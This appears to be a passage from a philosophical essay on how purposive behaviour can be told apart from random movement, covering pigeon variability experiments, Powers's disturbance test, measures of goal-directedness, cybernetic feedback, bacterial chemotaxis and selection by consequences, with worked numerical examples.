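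Some movements of isolated arms may still be purposive. *Lessons for Robotics From the Control Architecture of the Octopus* reports that an arm separated from the brain can recoil from an unpleasant stimulus. If the arm moves away from the stimulus wherever it is applied, the movement is organised toward a result without the brain's help. The extension may also have a biological purpose in Millikan's sense, if past extensions caught food. A record of the arm's movement isn't enough to establish either, because it doesn't show where the stimulus was or what past extensions achieved.

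### Rewarding pigeons for unpredictability

Disorder is poor evidence that behaviour lacks a purpose. Maye and colleagues point out that a female house fly's erratic turns in flight make it harder for a pursuing male to cut her off, even though he follows her turns only about 30 milliseconds later.

The psychologist Allen Neuringer showed that animals will vary their behaviour when variation is rewarded. In experiments that he and Page published in 1985, a pigeon pecked eight times on two keys, in any order. It got food only if its sequence of left and right pecks differed from each of its last 5 to 50 sequences, depending on the condition, and otherwise it got a time-out. Nergaard and Holth (2020), in *A Critical Review of the Support for Variability as an Operant Dimension*, report that the pigeons' sequences became more varied as the requirement rose from 5 to 25, and were slightly less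 varied at 50.

A pigeon that pecked either key at random with equal probability would do well under these rules. Eight pecks on two keys allow 2⁸ = 256 sequences, so the chance that a new sequence would differ from all of the last 50 is (255/256)⁵⁰, or about 82 per cent. A pigeon that always repeated the same sequence would get no food after the first trial.

An earlier experiment by Barry Schwartz had seemed to show that rewards could not make pigeons vary their pecking. Schwartz also required exactly four pecks on each key, and his pigeons earned food on only 36 per cent of trials. When Page and Neuringer ran his procedure with a computer that pecked at random, it succeeded on only 29 per cent. The four-peck requirement penalised randomness, because little more than a quarter of all sequences have four pecks on each key. When Page and Neuringer dropped it and required only that each sequence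 differ from the one before, pigeons earned food on more than 90 per cent of trials.

Neuringer thinks that animals have an inborn generator of random behaviour. In *The Predictably Unpredictable Operant*, Neuringer and Jensen argue that rewards can control how variable a response is, much as they control its force or frequency. One piece of evidence is an experiment by Morris in which pigeons had to produce four-peck sequences that differed from their last two. Fewer than 32 per cent of sequences qualified when the birds could peck freely, but about 75 per cent did when the lights went out for two seconds after every peck. If coin tosses had determined the pecks, 88 per cent would have qualified. Neuringer argues that memory of earlier pecks interferes with random behaviour, which would explain why the pauses helped.

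Nergaard and Holth agree that animals vary more when food depends on it, but they doubt that the food rewards variability itself. They suggest that food strengthens whichever sequence has just earned it. Repeating that sequence then earns nothing, so it weakens, while sequences the bird hasn't used for a while earn food. This cycle could produce varied pecking without a random generator. They also note that animals become more repetitive as food approaches, even when repetition can lose them the food, which would be odd if the food had been rewarding variability.

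On both accounts the pecking is purposive, because the pigeon varies its sequences as a result of being rewarded for doing so. Yet an observer with only a list of the pecks might think they were random. To find the purpose, he would have to change the rewards and see whether the pecking changed. In a study of preschool children, experimenters first rewarded new block constructions, and the children built increasingly varied ones. When they rewarded repetition instead, the children built a single form over and over.

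### The disturbance test

William Powers, the founder of perceptual control theory, thought that the way to discover a purpose is to interfere with it. His approach relies on compensation, as Frankfurt's account of guidance does. *Terminology of purposive behavior* (Powers, 1993) separates actions from their effects. Turning a steering wheel affects a car's direction, but so do crosswinds, so on a windy day a driver must keep turning the wheel by different amounts to hold a nearly constant position in her lane. The wear on her tyres is only a side effect, like the wear on the hinge in Ducasse's water tank.

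Powers's test for a controlled variable has four steps.

1. Guess which variable the behaviour is keeping at some value, for example the car's distance from the kerb.
2. Disturb that variable, and work out how far it would move if the driver did nothing.
3. Measure how far it actually moves. If it moves about as far as predicted, she was not controlling it.
4. If it moves much less, check that her actions cancelled the disturbance, and that they no longer do so when she can't perceive the variable.

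Suppose a gust would carry the car 2 metres to the right if the wheel stayed still, but the car moves only 0.1 metres. The steering must have moved it 1.9 metres to the left, cancelling 95 per cent of the disturbance. A gust from the other side that would carry the car 1 metre moves it only 0.05 metres, so the steering again cancels 95 per cent. If the driver had been turning the wheel at random, the steering would have added to the gusts as often as it opposed them.

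These results fit more than one goal. She could be keeping her distance from the kerb or heading for a church spire at the end of a straight road. A tester could distinguish the two by using cones to shift the edge of the lane half a metre. If she moves over by the same distance, she is steering by the edge.

Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, discusses a similar case from the philosopher Larry Wright. Freshwater plankton move up and down during the day. Wright says that experiments with artificial lights can show that the goal of this movement is to keep the light around them constant. Okasha thinks the behaviour probably evolved because of a benefit that accompanies the right level of light, such as safety from predators. The disturbance test would identify the light level as the controlled variable but would not reveal this benefit.

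Passing the test does not show that behaviour is purposed. Ducasse's water tank passes, though nobody thinks it intends anything. A marble in a bowl nearly passes too, since it rolls back to the bottom whenever someone pushes it up the side. The marble seems to be a counterexample to Powers's claim that consequences which recur in varied circumstances must be under control. Okasha reports that Ernest Nagel, who defined goals by how systems behave when disturbed, had to add a special condition to exclude it. Powers's fourth step also excludes it, because the marble has no perception for a tester to block, but applying that step requires examining how the marble works as well as where it goes.

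Failing the test proves less than passing it, because purposive behaviour can also fail. A frog's tongue may move too fast for the frog to correct its path, and a driver may not care exactly where in her lane she is. Okasha points out that people sometimes change their goals or give up when something gets in their way. Powers considers someone standing beside a lawnmower. A gentle push would show whether he is keeping his balance, but it would take different disturbances to find out whether he plans to mow the lawn or just wants to look busy.

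An experimenter could apply the test to the infants and the mobile by making the motor turn the mobile half as fast for each kick. An infant who was trying to keep the mobile turning at a certain speed should kick harder to compensate, whereas one who was kicking from general excitement would have no reason to. Removing the ribbon is less informative, because then no amount of kicking can restore the movement. The first tethered kick could not pass this test, because the infant made it without regard to the mobile.

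### Measuring how goal-directed behaviour is

Powers's test examines one guess at a time. Computer scientists have tried to measure how strongly a whole record of behaviour suggests a goal, often starting from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when this helps us predict it. In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) compared describing a system as a device, which maps inputs to outputs, with describing it as an agent, which acts to optimise some function. They used Bayes' rule to calculate the probability that a system is an agent given its behaviour. This probability rises when the agent descriptions predict the behaviour better than the device descriptions do. They illustrated the method with an object moving around a simple grid.

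MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, proposed a measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. In their example, a mouse stands between two places, one of which holds cheese, and goes to the cheese 80 per cent of the time. They compare two ways of predicting the mouse. One gives each direction a probability of one half. The other assumes that the mouse wants cheese but makes mistakes. Getting the cheese has a utility *U* of +1 and missing it has a utility of −1, and the model gives each action a probability proportional to exp(β*U*). The number β represents how reliably the mouse pursues the cheese. At β = 0 the model mouse moves at random, and as β grows it goes to the cheese more and more reliably. For a single choice among *n* actions, the score is

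MEG = max over β of E[log π_β(*d*) − log(1/*n*)]

where *d* is the action the mouse takes, π_β(*d*) is the probability that the model gave to that action, and E is the average over what the mouse does. For a series of choices, the terms for each choice add up.

The model fits the mouse's behaviour best when β = log 2. The two actions then have weights of 2 and ½, so the predicted probability of going to the cheese is 2/(2 + ½) = 0.8. The average log probability is 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2, or about −0.50, compared with log ½, or about −0.69, for the even guess. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two actions, and one that moved at random would score 0. A mouse that always went away from the cheese would also score 0.69, because the score reflects how unlikely it is that the behaviour is related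 to the cheese only by chance.

The score also depends on how hard the goal is to reach. MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure on simulated agents that had to cross a windy grid without falling off a cliff. As they enlarged the target area, even the best possible agent scored lower, because reaching an easy goal is weaker evidence that the agent was aiming for it.

MEG can mislead if we count a system's own movements as its goal. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that any system that always does the same thing in the same circumstances can then get the maximum score. An octopus arm that extends whenever someone stimulates it, for example, would count as perfectly directed at extending. The measure is useful only if we choose outcomes beyond the movement itself as the possible goals.

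Conversely, anything that chooses among its options with equal probability scores 0 for every goal. A pigeon that pecked perfectly at random in Page and Neuringer's experiment would earn food on most trials, yet score 0 for being directed at food. MacDermott and colleagues say that a low score may indicate only a lack of evidence. For the pigeon, other evidence could come from whether its pecking changed when the rewards did.

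A low score can also reflect a lack of ability. A mouse with a poor sense of smell may want the cheese and fail to find it. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) addresses this problem by measuring how fully a model uses its abilities when a task requires combining them. Most of the models tested, which came from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, did not fully use their abilities.

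*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) combined ability tests with disturbances. The agent's goal-directed behaviour held up when researchers changed its surroundings without changing the difficulty of its task, but irrelevant cues that resembled goals affected that behaviour. The researchers also looked for information about the goal in the agent's internal activity.

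*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that no measure of goal-directedness can be objective. In one example, a black hole replaces a mouse's cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. The mouse would reach the black hole as surely by moving at random as by following a plan, so its behaviour cannot show whether it was aiming there. This seems to be a problem with the situation more than with the measure, since an experimenter could put the mouse somewhere its route affected where it ended up.

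A stronger objection is that it is hard to specify the goal exactly. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want this particular piece, any cheese, or only an end to its hunger, and it may want to eat now or later. Experiments can test many of these possibilities, for example by swapping the cheese for another piece, but one can always think of more. Experiments can therefore rule out many goals without narrowing them down to one.

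Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that looking inside a system would show whether it has a goal. They trained up to 1,000 simple neural networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained another program to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The program did no better than chance. They conclude that systems can realise the same goal in too many different ways for it to be recognisable from their internals. This is weak evidence for such a general claim, because the networks only sorted data points into categories, which barely counts as pursuing a goal, and a different program might have succeeded.

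### Are goals facts or useful interpretations?

Dennett sees no sharp distinction between really having a goal and behaving as if one had it. On his view, we can attribute a goal to the mouse if doing so helps us understand and predict its behaviour. More than one attribution may help, so his view does not require a single correct description of what the mouse wants.

Okasha considers a more sceptical possibility, that people project goals onto nature. Biologists have described a tadpole's development, the control of body temperature and a salmon's migration as goal-directed, but these processes work in very different ways. They may have nothing in common except that they look purposeful to us, and psychologists have found that from an early age people tend to see purposes where there are none. Okasha argues that goal-directedness is a real category only if such processes share something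 internal. He thinks the best candidate is an inner state, not necessarily conscious, that represents the goal and helps to produce the behaviour.

This proposal may exclude too much. Rajcic and Søgaard cite a 2024 study by El-Gaby and colleagues in which cells in mouse brains tracked progress through a task. They interpret this to mean that the mice did not need to represent the goal explicitly to reach it. If they are right, an animal can behave in a reliably organised way without the inner state Okasha describes.

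Okasha is less sceptical about animals whose behaviour appears deliberate. If representations of goals cause much of what people do, he sees every reason to think they cause some of what other animals do. The psychologist Anthony Dickinson proposed two requirements for such behaviour. The animal must stop when it no longer wants the result, as some of the lever-pressing rats did, and it must be able to learn that food now depends on a different action. Okasha considers the second requirement too strict, because an animal could act on a desire without being able to work out what causes what. He also doubts that anyone can state exact behavioural criteria, because the link between representations and behaviour is too indirect.

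Okasha also thinks Dennett may well be right that no sharp line separates real goals from apparent ones. Experiments could not find such a line if it existed, because a perfect imitation of goal-directed behaviour would produce the same results as the real thing. But they can show that particular claims about an animal's mind are mistaken. Experiments indicate that *Portia*, one of the jumping spiders that take detours to their prey, chooses its direction at each moment by a simple rule based on whether it sees horizontal lines, even though it appears to scan the ground and plan its route.

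That counts against saying that the spider purposed its route, but not against calling the route purposive. The spider still gets around obstacles to its prey, just as the driver still cancels most of each gust, whether or not anyone finds it useful to talk about goals. People have to choose how to describe the result, for instance as reaching this insect or as getting food. The evidence limits that choice by showing which changes the spider compensates for.

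## How feedback gives movement a direction

The driver in a crosswind can correct for a gust because she sees the car move and turns the wheel in response. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow based a general account of purpose on feedback loops like this one. Wiener and Bigelow had been trying to build a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when an anti-aircraft shell reached it. The device was not a success, as Pickering recounts in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, but it led Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour as closing the gap between a current state and an intended one. The paper became a founding text of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines.

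### What the 1943 paper called random

Rosenblueth and his co-authors classified behaviour by what an object does and how this relates to what happens to it, ignoring its internal structure. They first set aside passive behaviour, in which the object does not supply the energy, such as that of a thrown stone. They then divided active behaviour into purposeful and "purposeless (or random)".

In their classification, "random" means only that behaviour has no goal. One of their examples of purposeless behaviour is a clock, whose performance they describe as orderly. They call it purposeless because its movement is not directed toward any specific final condition. A critic who says that movement without a goal is only random can therefore cite their definition, but it gives her no argument for her claim.

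"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" defines purposeful behaviour as behaviour that "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal". The goal is a final condition in which the object reaches a definite correlation in time or space with another object or event. A torpedo that seeks its target fits the definition. A gun does not, because people can also fire it at nothing in particular. A roulette wheel doesn't either, so a machine that someone built on purpose can still behave purposelessly.

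This definition does not require an intention, so a torpedo's behaviour can be purposive without being purposed. But it does require a goal, and in human action the three men put the goal before the movement. They argued that someone who decides to drink from a glass selects a purpose, not a movement, and the muscles then act automatically. They thought experimenters who stimulated the motor areas of the brain had not reproduced voluntary action because the stimulation set off a movement but not a purpose. Their account helps an output-first theorist do without intentions, but it contains no example of a goal that comes after the movement.

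They also claimed that "all purposeful behavior may be considered to require negative feed-back". In positive feedback, an effect adds to whatever produced it, as when a microphone too close to a loudspeaker makes the loudspeaker howl. In negative feedback, the object's distance from its goal controls what it does next, so as to reduce that distance.

The claim is hard to reconcile with their own classification, which includes purposeful behaviour without feedback. One of their examples is a snake that strikes at a frog so fast that it cannot use anything it sees during the strike to correct its movement. They wrote that signals from the goal are necessary "at some time", and the snake did see the frog beforehand, but a signal that comes before a movement isn't feedback from that movement. Their other example is a machine that someone has set to hit a luminous object but that cannot detect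 light, so it never receives a signal from its goal.

They had a stronger case when they said that continuous feedback makes purposeful behaviour more effective, particularly when the goal moves. That is enough for a defender of output-first cognition, who only has to show that feedback is one way, not necessarily the only way, for movement to acquire a direction.

### Correcting an error

A short equation describes the simplest loop. Let *x*ₜ be the state of the system at step *t*, for example a torpedo's heading, and let *r* be the value that the system corrects toward, which engineers call the set point. The error is *e*ₜ = *r* − *x*ₜ. At each step the system changes its state by some multiple *k* of the error, while the surroundings push it by an amount *d*ₜ:

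*x*ₜ₊₁ = *x*ₜ + *k e*ₜ + *d*ₜ

If *r* stays fixed, the next error is *e*ₜ₊₁ = (1 − *k*)*e*ₜ − *d*ₜ. If the torpedo starts 8 degrees off course and nothing pushes it, its later errors depend on *k*.

| *k* | Error in degrees at successive steps | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8, 8, 8, 8 | No feedback, so no correction |
| 0.5 | 8, 4, 2, 1 | Settles on course |
| 1.5 | 8, −4, 2, −1 | Overshoots, then settles |
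| 2.5 | 8, −12, 18, −27 | Overshoots further each time |
| −0.5 | 8, 12, 18, 27 | Positive feedback |

With *k* at 2.5, the torpedo responds to its error at every step and still misses. Rosenblueth and his colleagues saw the same pattern in people with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain at the back of the skull. When these patients lift a glass of water to drink, the hand swings more and more widely as it nears the mouth, and the water spills. They suggested that the cerebellum's main function is to control the feedback involved in purposeful movement. Whether or not they were right, the patients are clearly trying to drink, so purposive behaviour can fail because of how its feedback works.

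The equation also shows that, with feedback, some of a movement's causes can be random without making its course random. Suppose that the pushes are random, with a typical size of 1 degree. Without feedback they accumulate, and because random steps add up with the square root of their number, after 100 steps the torpedo is typically 10 degrees from its original heading. With *k* at 0.5, the same pushes typically leave an error of about 1.2 degrees, however long the torpedo runs.

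Each correction depends on the present error, not on the future state the corrections lead to. This answers Ducasse's worry about later events causing earlier ones. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow thought that teleology, the explanation of things by their ends, had been discredited mainly because people thought it required such backward causation. The equation does need a value for the set point, *r*, from the start, but whether a built-in set point is already a goal is a separate dispute.

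### A bacterium that cannot steer

The bacterium *Escherichia coli* swims in fairly straight runs, separated by brief tumbles that point it in a more or less random new direction. As it swims, receptors in its membrane respond to chemicals called attractants. If the concentration of an attractant is rising, the cell tends to delay its next tumble. As a result, it moves up the gradient, a behaviour biologists call chemotaxis.

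An example in one dimension shows how this works. The figures are illustrative. The cell swims at 20 micrometres a second along a line on which the concentration rises in one direction, "uphill". After each tumble it is equally likely to head uphill or downhill. Uphill runs last 1.2 seconds on average, downhill runs 1.0 second, and tumbles 0.1 second. An average minute has room for 25 runs each way:

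- The uphill runs take 30 seconds and cover 600 micrometres.
- The downhill runs take 25 seconds and cover 500 micrometres.
- The 50 tumbles take 5 seconds and cover no distance.

The cell therefore gains 100 micrometres a minute, a drift of about 1.7 micrometres a second. With swimming speed *v*, mean run times *T*ᵤ uphill and *T*ₐ downhill, and tumble time *τ*, the general formula is

drift = *v*(*T*ᵤ − *T*ₐ) / (*T*ᵤ + *T*ₐ + 2*τ*)

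If uphill and downhill runs last equally long, the drift is zero. Tumbles favour neither direction, so the whole climb comes from the uphill runs lasting an extra fifth of a second.

Individual cells stray a long way from this average. One may make 30 of its 50 runs downhill, and some runs are much longer than others. If a cell is equally likely to tumble at every moment of a run, a typical run moves it about 31 micrometres one way or the other (20 × 1.1 × √2). Over 50 runs, these random displacements produce a typical spread of 31 × √50, or about 220 micrometres. Over 500 runs, the spread is about 700 micrometres.

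| Time | Average gain from drift | Typical random spread | Cells that end up downhill of their start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 100 micrometres | 220 micrometres | About 1 in 3 |
| 10 minutes | 1,000 micrometres | 700 micrometres | About 1 in 13 |

Drift grows in proportion to time, but spread grows only with the square root of time, so drift overtakes spread after about five minutes. Someone who watched one cell for a minute would have almost no evidence that it was climbing. Ten minutes would give better evidence, though a cell with equal runs would still get 1,000 micrometres uphill about once in thirteen tries. After an hour, the average gain is 6,000 micrometres and the spread is only about 1,700, so chance no longer plausibly explains the climb.

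This loop is looser than the one in the equation. The cell in the example responds to whether its swimming is taking it to higher or lower concentrations, and the response changes only how long it keeps going. The cell has no set point and doesn't measure its distance from any point, so the loop doesn't quite fit the 1943 definition of negative feedback, which refers to a margin of error with respect to a fairly specific goal. But the effect of the movement still alters the movement, and here that is enough to produce a direction.

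### How little a real bacterium has to go on

In *E. coli chemotaxis is information-limited*, Mattingly, Kamino and colleagues (2021) tracked real cells in gradients of the attractant methyl-aspartate. The cells drifted uphill at speeds proportional to the steepness of the gradient, from about 0.4 micrometres a second in the shallowest to 1.7 in the steepest. The illustrative cell therefore climbs about as fast as the real ones did in the steepest gradient.

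The researchers also measured how long a cell keeps moving in one direction when there is no gradient. From this we can estimate a typical spread of about 150 micrometres after one minute and 470 after ten. This is less than in the example, partly because real cells swim in three dimensions and much of their movement is across the gradient. In the steepest gradient, ten minutes of drift would carry a cell about 1,000 micrometres, well above the spread. In the shallowest, it would carry the cell only about 260, so even a ten-minute track could easily be mistaken for random movement.

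To measure how much information the cells got about their progress, Mattingly and colleagues held other cells still and changed the concentration around them in small steps. They recorded the activity of the receptor-bound enzymes that pass the signal on toward the cell's motors, and how much this activity fluctuated when the concentration stayed the same. From these results and the swimming data, they calculated that a cell in a shallow gradient gets on the order of a hundredth of a bit of information per second.

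One bit of information is enough to tell which of two equally likely answers is right, such as whether a cell is heading uphill or not. A cell would need about one bit a second to get that much information before every tumble, but it gets only about a hundredth of that. It can still climb because its maximum climbing speed falls only with the square root of its information rate. At a hundredth of a bit a second, it should be able to climb at about 6 per cent of its swimming speed. The measured cells reached about 66 per cent of the maximum speed their information allowed.

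In *Chemotaxing E. coli do not count single molecules*, Mattingly, Kamino and colleagues (2024) calculated how much information a perfect sensor could get from attractant molecules arriving at the cell's surface. In shallow gradients, *E. coli* encodes only about a hundredth of this physical limit, because of noise in its own signalling.

These results count against the objection's second premise, that only a prior goal can single out a movement. Nothing singles out the direction of a bacterium's next run, and the cell mostly cannot tell whether its current run is a good one. It still climbs the gradient because a faint, unreliable signal about the results of its movements slightly changes how long they last, thousands of times an hour.

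### Taylor's objections

Many philosophers doubted that a loop of this kind has anything to do with purpose. In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950), Taylor attacked the 1943 definitions one by one. Rosenblueth and his co-authors had defined behaviour as any change in an object relative to its surroundings. Taylor pointed out that a still object would then be behaving whenever the things around it moved. He also complained that they never said what they meant by "correlation". In the ordinary sense, two things are correlated if they stand in some mutual relationship, so almost anything is correlated with something. A stone that rolls into a ditch, for example, is correlated with the ditch because it reaches a definite spatial relation to it.

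His more serious objection was that nobody can pick out the goal of a machine's movement without quietly relying on human purposes. A torpedo approaches a ship, but it also uses up fuel and moves further from the harbour. We may call the ship its goal only because the people who launched the torpedo wanted to sink the ship.

Rosenblueth and Wiener replied in the same year, complaining that Taylor objected to practically everything in the paper but never explained what he meant by purpose. *The Engineering of Purpose* quotes their example of a car that follows a man along a road to run him down. They asked what important difference it would make to the analysis of the car's behaviour if mechanical sense organs and controls guided it instead of a driver. They also denied that a designer's intentions determine a machine's goal. According to *The property of goal-directedness* (Tugby, 2024),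 they pointed out that a designer might build a weapon that is organised to kill innocent people, though he never meant it to.

In his rejoinder, Taylor admitted that he should have stated his own view, and he gave one much like Ducasse's, except that he used "belief" broadly. In his sense, a man whose chair collapses under him believed that it would hold him, even if he had never thought about the chair. Taylor also remarked that an agent need not watch his own behaviour to find out what his purpose is. He noted that Perry's 1917 article had discussed virtually the same thesis, with the same examples of the thermostat and the steam-engine governor.

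Much of this disagreement was about a word. The driver's pursuit of the man is purposed, and the automatic car's is only purposive. Rosenblueth and Wiener were right that the two cars might move in exactly the same way, and Taylor was right that only one of them has a driver who wants the man dead. Wimsatt (1970), in *Some Problems with the Concept of 'Feedback'*, observed that critics such as Taylor mainly objected to the word "teleological" and to the assumption that one can ignore what goes on inside a system. Both sides largely took the concept of feedback for granted.

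Taylor's point about picking out the goal is substantive, but Powers's disturbance test partly answers it. The torpedo turns when the ship turns, but it would carry on as before if somebody could move the harbour. So the ship is part of the feedback loop and the harbour is not, whatever anyone wanted. The test still leaves open whether the torpedo is following the ship or only the noise of its propellers.

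Taylor's paraphrase of "negative feedback" shows why the definition must include the goal. He suggested that an object is controlled by negative feedback when the effects of its behaviour act back on it to oppose what it is doing. A moving boat fits that description, because the water resists it more the faster it goes, and it settles at a steady speed. But the boat does nothing to correct its speed, so opposition can produce a stable result without anything in the system responding to error.

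### Searching for what is not there

According to the 1943 paper, a goal is a relation to some other object, and the object sends signals that guide the behaviour. Both parts of this account are hard to apply when the object isn't there. Suppose a cat crouches at a mousehole after the only mouse has left. The cat seems to be waiting for a mouse, but there is no mouse for it to reach or to send it signals. The philosopher Israel Scheffler raised this as the problem of the missing goal object. A person searching the house for keys that are at the office is in the same position.

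One reply is to judge the crouching by what it usually leads to. Cats that have crouched this way have sometimes caught mice, so this cat is after a mouse even if it fails. But as Tugby explains, Scheffler thought this reply creates a new problem, which he called the difficulty of multiple goals. Once behaviour can be directed at something it never reaches, the same crouch fits too many goals, since the cat might instead be waiting for a bird.

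Tugby doubts that we can identify the cat's goal by asking what it would do if a mouse came out, though he thinks this is the best chance for anyone who wants to define goals by behaviour alone. The cat would presumably chase the mouse, and keep chasing if the mouse dodged. But it would also go for a bowl of cream if one appeared, and it was not crouching there for cream. And if its owner produced some salmon just as the mouse emerged, the cat would ignore the mouse, even though it had been waiting for one. One can add that the cat would catch the mouse unless something interfered, but if "interfered" covers anything that prevents the catch, the claim is trivially true.

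These examples are good evidence that no simple "what if" statement defines "goal". They matter less if we only want to find out what the cat is after. Offering cream shows what the cat would do next, but not why it is crouching now. A better experiment would move the smell of mouse to a different hole. If the cat followed that smell, but did not move when the experimenter moved a smell of cream, that would connect its crouching with mice.

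Some philosophers say instead that the cat has an inner representation of a mouse, which determines its goal whether or not there is a mouse. Tugby objects that simple goal-directed systems can hardly have such representations. This objection is reasonable for thermostats but weak for cats. The main problem with the proposal is that it explains the cat's goal by the representation rather than by signals from the mouse, and so abandons the 1943 account in the cases that caused the difficulty.

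Hill, Oderberg and colleagues (2025), in *Mistakes in action*, offer an answer that works for much simpler systems. They argue that goal-directed activity starts and stops in response to markers, which are reliable signs of the thing that matters. Platelets, the cell fragments that begin blood clotting, react to a short sequence of amino acids on collagen, a protein they normally meet only when a blood vessel is damaged. They cannot detect the injury itself. Because a marker can occur without the thing it marks, the system can make mistakes. A lingering smell might keep the cat at the hole after the mouse has gone.

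The same idea explains the search for misplaced car keys. *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation* notes that past experience guides the searcher, not the future event of finding the keys. The explanation therefore holds even if the keys are never found. The searcher, though, does have the keys in mind. Hill and colleagues distinguish being goal-directed from having a goal, and the platelets need only be goal-directed.

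Mattingly's bacteria are a real case of a missing goal object, if their goal was food. *E. coli* senses methyl-aspartate but cannot digest it, so there was no food at the top of the gradient. The feedback worked just as well without it. Feedback explains how the cells climbed the gradient, but not why we should describe them as looking for food. Millikan would explain that by the past, when climbing similar gradients often led to nourishment. Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, base norms for behaviour on how an organism maintains itself, and would presumably say that the cells made a mistake because the climb did nothing to sustain them.

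### Which charges feedback answers

Feedback is a good answer to the charge that the cells' movement is statistically random. Real cells' runs last longer in one particular direction than in the other, although it may take a long record, or many short ones, to show the difference.

Feedback only partly answers the charge of blindness. Each new heading is blind, however long the bacterium has been swimming, because its tumbles never become better aimed. But the length of each run depends on how the run is going, so the series as a whole is not blind, even though the cell starts each movement without regard to where it leads. The same could be true of an infant's kicks, if the turning of the mobile affects how long she keeps kicking. For her kicks to become better suited to turning the mobile, she would also have to learn from their consequences.

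Feedback alone does not show that a movement is the agent's own. A loop can run inside a person without her guiding it, as when her pupils widen. Having a loop is not enough, since the torpedo has one too. If a bacterium's climb is something the cell does, that must be because of how the loop belongs to the cell.

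## How selection turns varied movement into purposive behaviour

A bacterium's tumbles never become better aimed, but when an animal learns, the results of its earlier movements affect which movements it makes later. This is selection, and it has three steps:

1. The animal or machine varies its movements.
2. The movements have different consequences, and a standard of correction determines which of these count as success.
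3. The animal or machine retains the more successful movements, which become more common while the others fade.

Steering, by contrast, corrects a movement already under way. In *Design for a Brain*, the British psychiatrist Ashby (1952) explains the difference using an aircraft's automatic pilot. When the plane rolls to the right, the device moves the flaps on the wings to roll it back to the left. If a mechanic connects the flaps the wrong way round, the device will keep making every small roll worse. Ashby had built a machine that could in principle fly the plane even with the flaps connected wrongly. It would also make the roll worse at first, but once the plane had rolled too far, it would keep changing its own connections until the plane levelled out. Selection can thus replace a bad way of steering with a better one.

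### Thorndike, Campbell and Skinner

The American psychologist Edward Thorndike shut hungry cats in boxes that they could open from the inside, for instance by pulling a loop of string. A cat would claw and bite at the bars and try to squeeze between them until it happened to pull the loop, and then it got out and ate. Over many trials the useless movements dropped out, until the cat pulled the loop almost as soon as it was in the box. Thorndike summed this up in 1911 as the law of effect. Movements that bring an animal satisfaction in some situation become more likely when that situation recurs, and movements that bring it discomfort become less likely.

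The cats presumably wanted to get out from the start, so their clawing had a goal. But they came to pull the loop because pulling it had opened the door. Wanting to get out doesn't explain why they pulled the loop rather than something else in the box.

In 1960 the psychologist Donald Campbell argued that every real gain in knowledge, including creative thought, depends on what he called blind variation and selective retention. A chess player who runs through possible moves in her head is also varying and testing, but the bad moves she imagines don't affect the game. Campbell's process needs a consistent test. If the loop opened the box on one trial and a different bar opened it on each of the others, the cat would have no movement worth retaining.

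The behaviourist B. F. Skinner had long compared reward with natural selection. In *Selection by consequences*, first published in 1981, he attributes human behaviour to three kinds of selection (Skinner, 1984). Natural selection shapes what a species inherits, rewards shape what each individual does during its life, and a third kind of selection shapes cultures, whose practices survive because of their effects on the group. The three are connected, since the ability to learn from rewards is itself inherited.

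All these explanations refer to the past, so they avoid the backward causation that worried Ducasse. A pigeon pecks because earlier pecks produced food, not because of the food it is about to get.

### A safe with ten dials

Selection does more than preserve lucky accidents. By keeping partial successes, it can greatly reduce the number of trials needed to reach a result. *The Architecture of Complexity* (Simon, 1962) illustrates this with a safe that has ten dials, each with 100 settings, and only one combination that opens it. There are 100¹⁰ = 10²⁰ combinations, so someone working through them would need about 5 × 10¹⁹ trials on average. If the lock is faulty and each dial clicks when it reaches its correct setting, each dial takes about 50 trials and the whole safe takes about 500.

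Even with the worst luck, a person will open the clicking safe within 1,000 trials, because each dial has only 100 settings. The chance of opening the silent safe within 1,000 trials is one in 10¹⁷.

The trials can be completely random. If the person spins each dial instead of working through its numbers, she will need about 100 spins per dial, or 1,000 altogether. But she must leave a dial alone once it has clicked. If she spins all ten dials again after every trial, the clicks don't help her, and she will need about 10²⁰ trials. So the safe opens quickly because she keeps her partial successes, whether she chooses her trials systematically or at random.

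The click stands for any sign of progress that comes before complete success. Simon's examples are a promising intermediate result in the search for a mathematical proof and, in evolution, a simple structure stable enough to become part of a larger one. He regards both as feedback from the environment.

The example is misleading for problems where partial success gives no signal. Suppose each group of dials clicks only when every dial in it is correct.

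| Dials in each group | Average number of trials | Time at one trial a second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 × 50 = 500 | 8 minutes |
| 2 | 5 × 5,000 = 25,000 | 7 hours |
| 5 | 2 × 5 billion = 10 billion | 320 years |
| 10 | 5 × 10¹⁹ | 1.6 trillion years |

Selection is therefore powerful only where success can be achieved in small enough parts. The safe's clicks are also unusually reliable, since a dial that has clicked never needs to move again. In real problems, a sign of progress can lead to a dead end, as when a walker in fog keeps going uphill and ends up on a hillock instead of the mountain. Simon warned that the safe may exaggerate the savings in evolution, because the example assumes that every arrangement is equally probable. Selection can also work without a target, unlike the search for a combination that somebody set in advance.

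### A machine that changes its own wiring

Ashby called his machine the homeostat. It has four units, each with a magnet on a pivot, and it works as follows.

1. Each unit sends out a current that depends on how far its magnet has swung from the centre. The currents push on the magnets of the other units.
2. A rotary switch in each unit determines how strongly, and in which direction, an incoming current pushes. Each switch has 25 positions, so the four switches have 25⁴ = 390,625 combinations. Ashby took the values from a table of random numbers.
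3. If the pushes counteract disturbances, the magnets settle at the centre and the switches stay where they are.
4. If the pushes add to disturbances, the magnets swing outward. When a magnet reaches about 45 degrees, its switch starts stepping from one position to the next.
5. When a new position brings the magnet back, the switch stops stepping, and the unit keeps that position for as long as it works.

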